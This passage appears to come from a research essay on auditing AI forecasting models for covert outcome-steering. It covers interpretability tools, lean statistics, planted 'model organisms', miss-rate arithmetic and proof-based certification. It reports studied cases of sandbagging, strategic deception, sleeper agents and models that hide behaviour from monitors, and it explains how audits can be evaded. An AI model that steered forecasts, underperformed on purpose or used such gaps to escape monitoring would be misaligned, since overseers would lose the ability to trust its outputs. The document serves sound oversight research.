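Several tools are meant to show what a network represents without a separate probe for each suspicion. They fail in different ways, so finding nothing means something different with each tool.

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features from a large set of activations, then describes each activation h as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ, with most of the a's equal to zero.

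Each feature in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is a direction in the activations, and researchers label it by looking at the text that activates it most. If an auditor finds no feature for "the monitor will lose its funding", the predictor may not represent that outcome, or the dictionary may have missed it. In the audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the dictionary had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias. A sparse autoencoder can still provide useful leads. In one group of AuditBench models, the agent found opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs without a sparse autoencoder and in 8 of 16 with one. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15.

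An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples, including questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no classification, and guessing the words before or after a given point. They tested the oracles on models with secrets. Some gave users hints about a secret word without saying it, and the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box tool. On models that followed a concealed instruction, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%.

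Oracles often guess when they have little to go on, and the tone of an answer doesn't show how reliable it is. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) found that some oracles say "No" to almost any yes-or-no question. On a test of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear, one oracle was right only half the time, but the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" still separated the two cases with an AUROC of 0.83. If an auditor asks whether the predictor is trying to influence the committee, the oracle's scores across many questions are more informative than its one-word answer.

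Asking repeatedly also helps. On the secret-word test, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases qualified. In the rest, the auditor would have no dependable answer, which is not the same as a negative result.

An oracle's correct answer can also be misleading. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that an oracle can reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that text. Given activations from a question about a funding committee, it might suggest a motive that any reader of the question could have guessed. The auditor should therefore give the question itself to an ordinary language model and ignore any suspicion that this model raises as often as the oracle does.

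The Opus 4.6 examples come from a natural language autoencoder, which has one network that turns an activation into a short text and another that rebuilds the activation from the text. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The auditor doesn't have to pose a question, which is useful when they don't know what to ask. The texts contain invented details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust broad themes more than specifics, and give more weight to claims that recur at several points in the input.

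The reconstructions capture about 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations, and an objective could be in the part they miss. The result also depends on which layer the auditor examines. In the model with the reward-model objective, the output of an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle mentioned reward models, while the output of one trained two-thirds of the way through did not. An auditor can also miss things by sampling too few tokens. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the tool read 50 tokens from each long response and found awareness of being tested less often than the model stated it openly.

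In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds a direction in the activations that tends to make the model say that word, now or later. To do this, the researchers measured how a small change to the activations at layer ℓ affects the final layer and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

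J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

where t is the position of the change and t′ is the same position or a later one. Applying J to an activation and then using the model's normal output step gives a ranked list of words. In a model trained to please reward models, the list included "reward" and "bias". In a model disposed to write malicious code, it included "secretly" and "trick".

The basic version of the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. It also doesn't read most of a model's features. When the researchers suppressed the part it does read, the model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Finding no suspicious words in a predictor would therefore be some evidence against elaborate reasoning about the committee,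 but much weaker evidence against an automatic habit of discounting good news about monitors.

A predictor that returns only a number has no vocabulary for the lens to use. The same calculation would give one direction per layer, the one that usually raises the probability, but wouldn't show why it does. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders also pose a problem, because researchers normally build them from a copy of the model under study, so that model has to be able to write. Karvonen and colleagues cite work in which one model reads another's activations, though models seem to explain their own better.

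Using a copy of the suspect model is risky because the copy might inherit any tendency to conceal things. Karvonen and colleagues built their oracles from the models as they were before anyone added a secret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from the suspect model and still found the objective. A predictor trained from scratch may have no earlier version that the auditor can trust.

### Looking for errors that favour one outcome

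In an audit of a predictor, each hypothesis is that the predictor favours a particular outcome, such as the expansion of AI companies or the survival of its own line of models. Such a preference may show up in its errors. If the predictor skews its answers to promote an outcome, its errors on otherwise unrelated questions should lean in the direction that would help bring that outcome about.

An auditor could look for this pattern in questions that have since been resolved and weren't in the training data. The method below is untested. For each hypothesis, people who haven't seen the forecasts give every question a label d. The label is +1 if a higher forecast would promote the suspected outcome, −1 if a lower one would, and 0 if the forecast makes no difference. With p as the forecast and o as the result (1 if the statement proved true, 0 if false), the average lean over the n questions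 labelled +1 or −1 is

B = (1/n) × Σ d(p − o).

A well-calibrated predictor without this preference should have a B close to zero. Ordinary calibration checks can miss the lean, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a predictor gave a forecast of 0.60 on 800 questions:

| Forecast that would promote the suspected outcome | Questions | Proved true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 400 | 220 | 55% |
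| Lower | 400 | 260 | 65% |
| All | 800 | 480 | 60% |

The predictor is perfectly calibrated overall, but its forecasts were five percentage points too high where a high forecast would help the suspected outcome and five points too low where a low forecast would help it, so B is 0.05. With 800 questions, this is almost three standard errors from zero. For a lean of 0.02 to be two standard errors from zero, the audit would need about 2,500 questions, assuming forecasts near one half.

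The auditor will probably want to try many hypotheses, and some will fit by chance. If the auditor tests 20 unrelated preferences with a threshold of two standard errors, an honest predictor would fail about one test. The auditor can guard against this by searching for patterns in half of the questions and testing only the best candidates on the other half. An AI agent like the one in AuditBench could propose hypotheses from the first half, as long as it never sees the second.

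An honest mistake can also produce a consistent bias. If published papers exaggerate how well safety monitors work, a predictor trained on them may be too optimistic about every monitor, so the auditor's questions should be as unrelated as possible. A preference for large AI companies could affect forecasts about monitors, court cases, export rules and elections, whereas a mistaken belief about monitors should affect only the forecasts about monitors. A general tendency to overrate large companies would be harder to distinguish from a preference. To separate them, the auditor could repeat the questions while changing who the predictor is told will read the answers, as in the test on settled facts. An honest mistake should stay the same even when the predictor is told that its answer will go into a file nobody reads.

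If a lean remains after these checks, the auditor can use the internal tools to compare activations on the most affected questions with activations on similar questions that show no lean, looking for a representation of the suspected outcome. Removing that representation should reduce B on new questions without making the forecasts less accurate elsewhere. If B doesn't change, the auditor may have the wrong representation, or the lean may have a different cause.

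The resolved questions will also leave out any monitor that never got a trial because its forecast was low. The laboratory could reduce this problem by testing a random sample of low-rated proposals. If it tested one in 20, it would eventually learn whether low forecasts were generally too low, but any one misleading forecast would still have a 95% chance of going unchecked.

### Errors kept for rare questions

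A lean is visible only if it affects enough of the sampled questions. Suppose the predictor misleads its readers on one question in 10,000, chosen because the stakes are high, and the auditor checks 2,000 resolved questions at random. The sample has an 82% chance of containing no misleading answers. If it does contain one, that error will barely change the average, just as it barely changed the Brier score.

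Oak is the closest existing example. It underperformed only on computer-security challenges, and only when the prompt listed its tools in the usual format, with four-space indentation. Two-space indentation restored its full ability. The investigators had a chance of noticing because the test suite included 78 of these challenges. In the first phase, prompting Oak differently raised its score on them by 8 percentage points, which led the team to suspect the right task. If Oak had deliberately failed just one of the 78, its score could have changed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

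Internal tools don't remove this difficulty, because the auditor still has to include questions that would trigger the behaviour. For example, a probe caught the planted model's denials with business customers but not with free users. For the rarest and most important decisions, there may be no resolved examples, so the auditor would have to invent some, and the predictor might recognise that they were invented.

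## Measuring what the tools miss and what a clean result is worth

Suppose the auditor runs all of these tests on the laboratory's predictor and finds nothing. How much this should reassure the laboratory depends on how often the tests would have caught a predictor that was steering. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* identifies this problem of validation as one of two major challenges for alignment audits, along with the amount of human time they take.

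A clean result can be almost no evidence that a problem is absent. *CleanScore* (2026) describes an audit that checks whether language models have an advantage on the public form of benchmark questions. In simulations with 200 audited items, its strict decision rule flagged a planted ten-point advantage only 5% of the time on one benchmark and 11% on another. With no advantage planted, it raised a false alarm at most 0.4% of the time. If someone initially saw a 10% chance that a model had this advantage, a clean result at the 5% detection rate would lower that to 9.6%. A looser rule caught the same advantage in 96% and 100% of the simulated audits, so the strict rule missed it because its threshold was high, not because there was too little data.

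### Building predictors that steer

Nobody has a set of real predictors known to steer outcomes, so an auditor would have to measure a tool's miss rate on test models built to do so. Researchers usually call these model organisms, and *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* compares them to laboratory mice in which scientists recreate a disease to study it. If a tool flags 45 of 60 such models, its miss rate is 25%. The auditor also needs to run the tool on honest predictors, because a tool that flagged every model would have a miss rate of zero.

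The honest predictors have to closely match the steering predictors and be equally able to forecast how the funding committee will react to their answers. If only the steering predictors could make such forecasts, a probe that detected the forecast would get a perfect score on the set, but would flag every capable honest predictor in real use.

One untested way to build a fair set of planted predictors starts with training a predictor on settled questions and on conditional questions about how readers respond to forecasts. The builder then makes two copies and continues training both on the same simulated funding decisions by a committee. One copy is rewarded only for accuracy, and the other also gets a bonus whenever the committee drops a monitor made by a fictional company called Red. The builder then checks that both copies forecast the committee's reactions equally well, and that those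 reactions affect only the second copy's answers about monitors. The full set would repeat this with other favoured outcomes, other starting networks and other routes to steering, including selection on live questions, which can produce a habit of steering that doesn't depend on forecasting an answer's effects. Some of the planted predictors should steer often and others on one question in a thousand.

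In a simulated world, the builder can also check the labels with the consequence-invariance condition of Bengio and colleagues, because a simulation can shuffle futures in a way that real questions usually don't allow. If a coin toss decides whether a monitor is named Red or Blue, and nothing else distinguishes the two companies, swapping the names should not change an honest predictor's forecast. A copy that gives the same monitor 0.6 under one name and 0.4 under the other violates the condition.

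The sandbagging game at the UK's AI Security Institute included a check that could also be applied to planted predictors. Taylor and colleagues required each underperforming model to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task when the prompt contained a password, which proved that the model still had the ability. Innocent models could score no more than five points below the models they came from. A planted predictor could likewise return 0.6 for the monitor with a password and 0.2 without it, so the builder would know that the network could still produce the honest estimate. Taylor and colleagues caution that hidden abilities may be easier to elicit from models with passwords than from models that underperform because of goals they developed themselves.

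Searches of the preprint literature found no set of steering predictors matched with honest ones. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys research on predictions that change what they predict, but researchers in that field look for algorithms that perform well under the conditions their own predictions create. None of AuditBench's 14 planted behaviours involves steering outcomes through forecasts. The simplest learners that Krueger and colleagues trained did influence their environment, but they have only one or two parameters, which is too few to test a probe on.

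### Which examples count as deception?

Even a planted model needs a correct label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider getting correct labels the main bottleneck for research on detecting deception. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Labelling an example as strategic therefore means making a claim about the system's beliefs and goals, and they give three reasons why such claims are uncertain.

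One possibility is that the behaviour is a reflex. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape and an opossum plays dead by instinct, so neither deceives strategically. A poker player does, because he bluffs to change what an opponent thinks and would play differently against an opponent who thought differently.

A language model is harder to place on this scale. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. The training rewarded favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants of disfavoured nationalities more critically. That might be a plan to get round the monitor, or just a habit of writing harshly about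 some people. Smith and colleagues would guess it was a habit, because the training was so narrow.

A planted predictor that answered 0.2 whenever a question mentioned the funding committee would raise the same doubt about whether it had a goal or only a reflex. They advise changing the circumstances to see whether the behaviour changes. The auditor could tell the predictor that this committee funds the monitors with the lowest forecasts. A predictor trying to get the monitor dropped would then raise its forecast, while one with a reflex would still answer 0.2.

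Role-play is another source of uncertainty, because many deception datasets put the model in a fictional scenario. In one prompt from the MASK benchmark, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents, and the president asks whether they are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with descriptions of its rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked the model what job the author of a prompt probably had, it very often named AI safety research or AI engineering for MASK prompts, but rarely for prompts from real users. An auditor who tells a copy of the predictor to misreport its estimates has the same problem, since the copy may only be following instructions and have no tendency to influence anyone.

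A prompt can also change what a model treats as true instead of making it lie. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they had great difficulty getting it to drop the claim. This didn't happen when they told it to pretend to be Qwen, so they think the original prompt had changed its beliefs about its identity. Similarly, a predictor that reads about the committee's doubts might lower its real estimate for the monitor from 0.6 to 0.2. An auditor who labelled the 0.2 a lie because the predictor had answered 0.6 elsewhere would be training a deception probe on an honest answer.

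With people and animals, actions that contradict a claim are often the best evidence of deception. Smith and colleagues point out that a model that only converses provides little such evidence. A predictor provides even less because it only gives answers.

### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues assess five ways round these problems and find that none is enough. One is to look for any statement that the model represents as false, whatever its motive. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, but reflexes, role-play and altered beliefs make them hard to label too. Another is to take labels from the model's written reasoning. This works fairly well when a current model openly plans to deceive, but any deception that the model doesn't write down is labelled "honest", so a detector that recognised only written plans would look perfect. This approach can't be used for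 a predictor that returns a number without reasoning.

Smith and colleagues began their project optimistic about planted test models and became less so. Ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does rather than what it believes, so it may plant only a reflex. Training on synthetic documents can sometimes implant a false belief, but researchers then have to check whether it took hold, using the same methods they would use on any other model. Training the model to hide the belief makes this check harder.

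Another option is to study suspicious behaviour that nobody planted, particularly in AI agents, whose actions leave more evidence than conversation does. Smith and colleagues favour this, among other directions, but natural cases have more competing explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in such settings. Finally, detectors that work on simple cases might generalise to serious ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but nobody can show that they do without confirmed serious cases. They expect simple kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms, which would make generalisation less likely.

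These objections are weaker for outcome-steering in a simulated world. The auditor's claim is about what influences the predictor's answers, and a builder who controls the consequences of those answers can test the claim by changing the consequences, without first working out what the predictor believes. But simulation can't show whether a predictor that came to steer by accident would look the same inside as one built to steer.

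### How training changes what tools find

The method researchers use to plant a behaviour in a model can make it much easier or harder to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 models that had planted behaviours with the originals. Training on a single narrow subject left such strong traces that an AI agent could identify the subject from activations on apparently unrelated text. The paper concludes that these traces are artificially strong, because ordinary training uses many kinds of data and would leave weaker, more scattered traces.

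Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless quirks in language models with about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a fixation on submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. On average, activation oracles led to a correct identification of the quirk 41.1% of the time. The researchers then trained new models of a different design on the first models' responses. The new models showed the quirks about as often as the originals, but the success rate fell to 16.3%. An auditor would therefore measure a miss rate of about 59% on the first group and 84% on the second.

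Mixing unrelated text into the training data is one proposed way to make models with planted quirks more realistic. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two and about the same in four. Their best results also generally depended on comparing the altered model with the original model, and a predictor trained from scratch has no original to compare it with.

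Tests on models with planted behaviours can underrate a tool as well as overrate it. Planting a behaviour can damage a model's general abilities. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reanalysed 19 of the models with harmless quirks using the logit lens, a simple method for reading words out of activations. The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). If damage makes behaviour harder to read, a tool could work better on an undamaged predictor than on the damaged models used to test it.

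Wang and colleagues also planted biases about patients' race, gender and age in medical models, and found no consistent relationship between a model's abilities and how much of its bias the Jacobian lens detected. The lens detected more of the racial bias in models with better medical accuracy, but less of the gender bias in models that conversed better. These are correlations, so they don't show that damage from planting the biases caused the differences. To limit the damage, Wang and colleagues recommend averaging a planted model's weights with the original's. In one model with the age bias, an average of 80% planted model and 20% original kept the bias at full strength and recovered some of the lost ability.

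An auditor should therefore plant the same steering behaviour using several training methods and report the miss rate for each. A single average would depend mostly on which methods were included.

### The value of one clean result

An auditor who knows the miss rate can calculate how much a clean result lowers the probability that the predictor steers. In this example, where all the figures are illustrative, the auditor starts with a 10% probability of steering, based on the predictor's training record. The detection rate is 46.9%, the average success rate of AuditBench's white-box tools on the group of models where they helped. The false alarm rate is 5% of honest predictors.

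Out of 1,000 such predictors, 100 steer and 900 are honest. The tool clears about 53 of those that steer and 855 of the honest ones, so 53 of the 908 clean results belong to predictors that steer, or 5.8%. In general, if p is the starting probability, m the miss rate and a the false-alarm rate,

P(steers, given a clean result) = pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − a)).

The 46.9% is only a stand-in for a detection rate, because it measures how often an AI agent named a planted behaviour. Naming can be harder than detection, since an auditor may correctly conclude that something is wrong without identifying it. But this test may also have been easier than detection, because the agent knew there was a behaviour to find and had ten guesses. The agent that Sheshadri and colleagues used always submits its guesses, so it would also have reported a planted behaviour in any model that had none.

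The result also depends heavily on which models are tested. Averaged across all the tools in AuditBench, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest of the four groups and 22.2% on the hardest. At the lower rate, a clean result would lower the 10% only to 8.3%.

Reports should give detection rates together with false-alarm rates, as *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) does. Its AI auditor, with all of its tools, detected 60.1% of harmful fine-tuning attempts at a 5% false-alarm rate, 56.2% at 1%, and only 6.2% with no false alarms. The auditor sometimes did better with fewer tools. With one smaller set, it detected 45.3% with no false alarms.

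If tools with the same error rates fail independently, each clean result multiplies the odds of steering by 0.531/0.95, or about 0.56. It then takes nine clean results to bring the probability of steering below 0.1%, or 24 at the 22.2% detection rate. Nine tests would also produce at least one false alarm for 37% of honest predictors.

### Steering that every tool misses

The tools probably don't fail independently. Two probes may read the same layer and learn from the same planted models, so a predictor that escapes one is likely to escape the other. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) gives a simple way to measure this. The chance that a second reviewer catches what the first missed is

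1 − P(both miss) / P(first misses).

Suppose two tools each miss 53.1% of the planted predictors. If they fail independently, together they will miss about 28%, and the second will catch 46.9% of what the first missed. But if the auditor finds that 45% of the predictors escape both tools, the second catches only about 15% of what the first missed. In the same paper's numerical model, an internal auditor from the same model family as the system under review finds and reports at most 5.9% of what the system missed, depending on the type of fault. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from tests of real auditors.

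Suppose 20% of steering predictors are invisible to every tool. They make up 2% of all predictors, compared with 90% that are honest. Even if further testing eliminated every other steering predictor, and ignoring false alarms, the remaining probability would be 2/(2 + 90), or about 2.2%. The table keeps the average detection rate at 46.9% for the first test and assumes that the invisible predictors set off as many false alarms as honest ones:

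| Clean results | All failures independent | One in five invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| 9 | 0.06% | 2.2% |

The probabilities in the two cases are the same after one test but differ by a factor of almost 40 after nine, and the auditor can't tell from the clean results which case applies. Planted models can reveal a shared blind spot only if some of them fall within it.

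The starting probability and the miss rate may also be linked. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview for not explicitly acknowledging that success at aligning a model may not be independent of success at assessing its alignment. For example, a laboratory that misunderstands how its predictor represents consequences may be more likely both to train a predictor that steers and to build a probe that misses the steering. Redwood Research also objected that the auditing games cited as evidence didn't clearly represent the real assessment and had failed to catch a planted model of comparable ability.

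### How many planted models are enough?

A tool can have a perfect record on a small set of planted models and still have a high miss rate. If its true miss rate is m, the chance that it misses none of n planted models is (1 − m)ⁿ. For 60 models, this chance falls to 5% when m is 4.9%, so an auditor who sees no misses in 60 can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below that limit. A single miss in 60 raises the limit to 7.7%. Lowering it to 1% takes 300 models with no misses. With ten models, the number in the sandbagging games, the limit would be 26% even with a perfect record.

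These limits assume that the models are independent examples. AuditBench's 56 models cover only 14 behaviours. If a tool tends to find all four versions of a behaviour or none, the set provides about as much evidence as 14 models, and a perfect record would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 19%. An auditor can't solve this problem by making 300 slightly different copies of one steering predictor.

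A large set of planted models would be worth the effort. With the same 10% starting probability and 5% false alarms, one clean result from a tool with a 1% miss rate would lower the probability to about 0.12%, almost as low as eight independent clean results from the weaker tool would. But the measured miss rate may not hold for predictors unlike the planted models. If those models all misreport an internal estimate, 300 successes don't show that the tool would catch a predictor that weighs the evidence unfairly before it forms an estimate.

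### Testing until something passes

How the developer got a clean result also matters. Suppose a tool's result varies randomly between runs, and the developer runs it up to three times and reports the first clean result. Suppose also that a steering predictor gets at least one clean result in three runs 90% of the time, and an honest predictor almost always does. The reported result would then lower the probability that the predictor is steering only from 10% to 9.1%. Three clean results out of three would have lowered it to 1.9%, if the runs were independent.

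Discarding any predictor that fails and training a new one seems safer, but a pass is less reassuring after several failures, because the failures are probably evidence about the training method. If they weren't, the first predictor to pass would still have a 5.8% chance of steering. Suppose instead that the developer's method is equally likely to be a good one, which produces steering predictors 1% of the time, or a bad one, which produces them 19% of the time, for the same 10% average. If three predictors fail and the fourth passes, the method is probably the bad one, and the fourth has about an 11% chance of steering, slightly higher than before any testing.

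The evidence weakens most when the developer uses the tool to change the predictor. Training against an alarm can remove the steering, or it can remove only the signs that the tool detects. If it always removed only the signs, all 1,000 predictors in the earlier example would eventually pass and 100 would still steer. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a toy model, where measured alignment stays roughly constant as systems grow while true alignment falls towards zero, because the audits find a shrinking share of the failures. The auditor should therefore keep some tools and planted models secret from the developer until training has finished.

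### What the audit report should state

Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its own models is a useful precedent. Anthropic (2025) stated the date after which it considered no new evidence, explained why it had redacted some passages, and published reviews by an internal team and by METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems. A report on a predictor should also include:

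- The exact claim, the version of the weights, and the questions and readers that the audit covered.
- The starting probability, as a range, with the evidence from the training record behind it.
- Every test in the order the auditor ran it, including failures and abandoned tests, and the rule for raising an alarm, which the auditor should fix in advance.
- The number of predictors the developer trained and rejected, and whether the developer could use any of the audit's tools during training.
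- For each tool, the number of planted predictors it missed and honest ones it flagged, separated by how the builder produced them.
- The number of planted predictors that all the tools missed together.
- The kinds of steering for which the auditor had no planted examples.

The auditor can then give the final probability as a range. Suppose the starting probability was between 2% and 20%, and the tools together missed 12 of 60 planted predictors and flagged 3 of 60 honest ones. A clean result would lower the probability to between 0.4% and 5%. But if 20 of the 60 planted predictors had learned to steer from another model's answers, and the tools missed 8 of those, the range for that kind of predictor would be 0.9% to 9.5%. The auditor should report both ranges, since nobody knows which planted predictors a naturally steering one would resemble.

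## What a certificate of absence would require

A range such as 0.4% to 5% might be acceptable for a predictor that helps a laboratory choose between research proposals, but less so for a guardrail that decides whether an AI agent may act. For a guardrail, people would want a **negative certificate**, which is justified assurance, with a stated probability and scope, that the predictor does not steer outcomes.

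An auditor who wants to show that a predictor steers needs only one convincing case. To show that it doesn't, the auditor would need an explanation of how the network produces its answers, and would have to establish four things about that explanation:

- It accounts for everything in the network that could move an answer by more than a stated amount.
- It holds for every question within the scope, including questions nobody has asked yet.
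- The network really works in the way it describes, and doesn't just give the same answers.
- It still applies after any change to the weights or to the code around them.

### What the tools leave unexplained

Natural language autoencoders capture 60 to 80% of the variation in activations, but a small part of that variation may determine the answer, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the computation they capture.

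*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) comes closer to measuring computation, in a 33-million-parameter language model that writes short stories. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with a single set of features. The researchers rebuilt part of a layer from these features and scored how well the model then predicted text. A score of 1 means it did as well as before, and 0 means it did no better than with that part of the layer set to zero. The average score was above 0.9 in the first layer but only 0.13 in the last.

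This crosscoder had 1,536 features and took less than three hours to train on one processor, so a larger one would probably do better. But even a score of 0.99 wouldn't justify a certificate, because the score is an average and the missing 1% could be concentrated in a few answers. The unexplained part of the network would have to shift a single answer by 1.79 in log-odds to lower the forecast for the safety monitor from 0.6 to 0.2. The auditor would need to prove that the unexplained part can't cause a shift that large on any question within the scope.

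Features also affect each other. When the researchers kept only the largest feature at each neuron, they preserved about 10% of what the full set of features recovered. Training the crosscoder to avoid such interactions raised this to 63%. They also report preliminary evidence of significant interactions in "sleeper agents", which are models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. In a predictor, the features for "funding committee" and "safety monitor" could each look harmless, and the steering could arise only when the two combine.

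### Turning an explanation into a proof

A mathematical proof could show that the unexplained part doesn't matter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 tiny transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and about 8,000 weights. The models pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and on average they are right 99.92% of the time.

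The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible input, which for the model Gross and colleagues studied means 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs. A shorter proof requires some understanding of how the model works. They found that its attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to. This let them check far fewer cases, and they assumed the values that would reduce accuracy most for anything the explanation didn't cover.

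| Method of proof | Proved accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | about 140 trillion |
| Split the model into three paths and check each one | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Also use the explanation of how the paths work | 70.2% | about 2 million |

The models are equally accurate in every row. The proved bound drops because shorter proofs must allow for more that the explanation leaves out. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats such proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a better explanation gives a higher bound from a shorter proof.

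The main obstacle to scaling this up is that errors compound. Each part of a network has some behaviour that looks like noise, and if researchers don't know how the noise in one part combines with the noise in the next, they have to assume the worst combination, so the estimated total can grow quickly even when the real effect is small. *Interactions between crosscoder features* sets out how to build such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, so that researchers would not have to write one by hand for every model. For the 33-million-parameter model, the method gives a meaningful bound for one type of layer at a time, but none for the whole network.

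Accuracy is also the wrong property to prove when auditing a predictor. A proof of 95.3% accuracy allows wrong answers on any 787,000 or so of the 16.8 million inputs, so a predictor that misled its readers on one question in 10,000 would easily pass.

A more useful theorem would cover every question in the scope. For instance, it might state that the answer to a question about a settled fact never moves by more than 0.01 when the reader changes from an automated scorer to the funding committee. The earlier test checked only a sample of these questions, while the theorem would guarantee the result for all of them. Gross and colleagues' method applies to any aspect of performance that researchers can specify formally, but nobody has a formal definition of "questions that differ only in who is reading". Researchers also can't run every question, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows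 about 10⁴⁷⁰ questions that are 100 tokens long.

### Proofs at the scale of GPT-2

Researchers have proved much weaker claims about larger networks. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined whether an attention head in GPT-2 keeps attending most to the same word when the numbers that represent the input change slightly. The small version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters.

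Earlier research had labelled two heads in GPT-2's first layer as detectors of repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences with a repeated name. When they allowed changes of up to 0.0005, they could certify one head on every sentence but the other on only 1.7% of them. Looking at individual inputs had not revealed this large difference between the heads.

The method could no longer certify either head when changes of up to 0.002 were allowed. The paper estimates that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 cover only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certified region around a sentence contains no other sentence. For deeper layers, the results also depend on sampled estimates with a safety margin. Showing that an attention pattern is stable is also far from showing what a network is trying to achieve.

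Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, rebuilt part of a model of about the same size to make it easier to verify. The task was to close a quotation with the right mark, single or double. Somani removed a type of operation that complicates proofs, replaced the relevant attention heads with short symbolic programs, and retrained only the connections that read those programs' output. An automated solver then took 67 seconds to verify a circuit with three connections on 1,280 fixed prompts. It confirmed that the circuit always chose the right mark, ignored irrelevant changes to the prompt, needed all three connections, and gave the same answer when its final activations changed slightly.

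The laboratory's auditor would like to prove that the model ignores irrelevant changes in the reader's identity. For a fixed list of prompts, anyone can establish this by running the model on all of them. The solver adds more when it covers infinitely many cases, as it did for small changes to the final activations.

Somani states that the solver verified the rebuilt circuit, not the original model. The method worked less well on a similar task with brackets, where the extracted circuit matched the required answers exactly only when it kept all 144 attention heads. An early experiment on a much smaller model shows why an auditor has to prove that an explanation is faithful. After Somani installed a program and retrained the network, it gave the right answers again, but it had learned to bypass the program, so anyone who read the program would have found a clear and correct method that the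 network wasn't using.

Updates are another difficulty, because Somani's proof no longer applies once a developer changes the weights. It covers only one frozen set of weights and one frozen list of prompts, and it assumes exact arithmetic rather than the rounded arithmetic that computer chips perform. Gross and colleagues' approach works better for updated models, because they could run the same proof procedure on all 151 of their models and get a new bound for each. A predictor that its developers update every month would need a certificate that can be recomputed this way. Even then, a retrained network might solve the problem in a new way, and the old explanation would give a much weaker bound.

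### Heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has proposed aiming for heuristic explanations, which are weaker than proofs. Like a proof, a heuristic explanation uses a network's structure to reason about how it will behave, but it gives only an estimate. When researchers know of no relationship between two quantities, they treat the quantities as independent instead of assuming the worst. If someone later finds a relationship, they add it to the explanation and revise the estimate.

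The worst case, which a proof has to allow for, can be much larger than the typical case. Suppose 100 unexplained parts of the predictor can each move an answer by 0.02 in log-odds, up or down. If they all push the same way, the total is 2.0, which could lower a forecast from 0.6 to 0.17. If the parts are independent, the total is typically about 0.2, which would lower it only to 0.55.

A negative certificate only has to hold to a stated probability, so a heuristic estimate's lack of certainty doesn't rule it out. But steering could consist of exactly the relationships that the estimate leaves out. A network that lowers its forecasts to affect funding might do so through many small parts that all lower the forecasts on the same questions. A heuristic estimate will treat this pattern as noise until somebody notices it. LawZero's chatbot example had the same weakness, because its tiny probability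 depended on 10,000 errors having separate causes.

The Center's work on anomaly detection offers a partial answer. Researchers would explain why a predictor gives good answers on questions they trust, then flag any new question where its answer depends on something outside that explanation. If the forecast for the monitor depended on the committee's reaction, and no forecast in the archive had depended on anything similar, the auditor would get a warning without having to describe steering in advance. But researchers would need to find such explanations automatically for a large network, and they don't yet know how to do this reliably.

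### Checks before there is anything to hide

An auditor who waits until training has finished may face a network that already steers and can recognise an audit. Hubinger proposes verifying myopia during training to avoid this, and the same approach could use any property that rules out steering. The auditor would check for the property repeatedly and intervene as soon as the network lost it.

For these checks to provide assurance, training also has to meet three conditions:

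- It starts from a network that does not steer.
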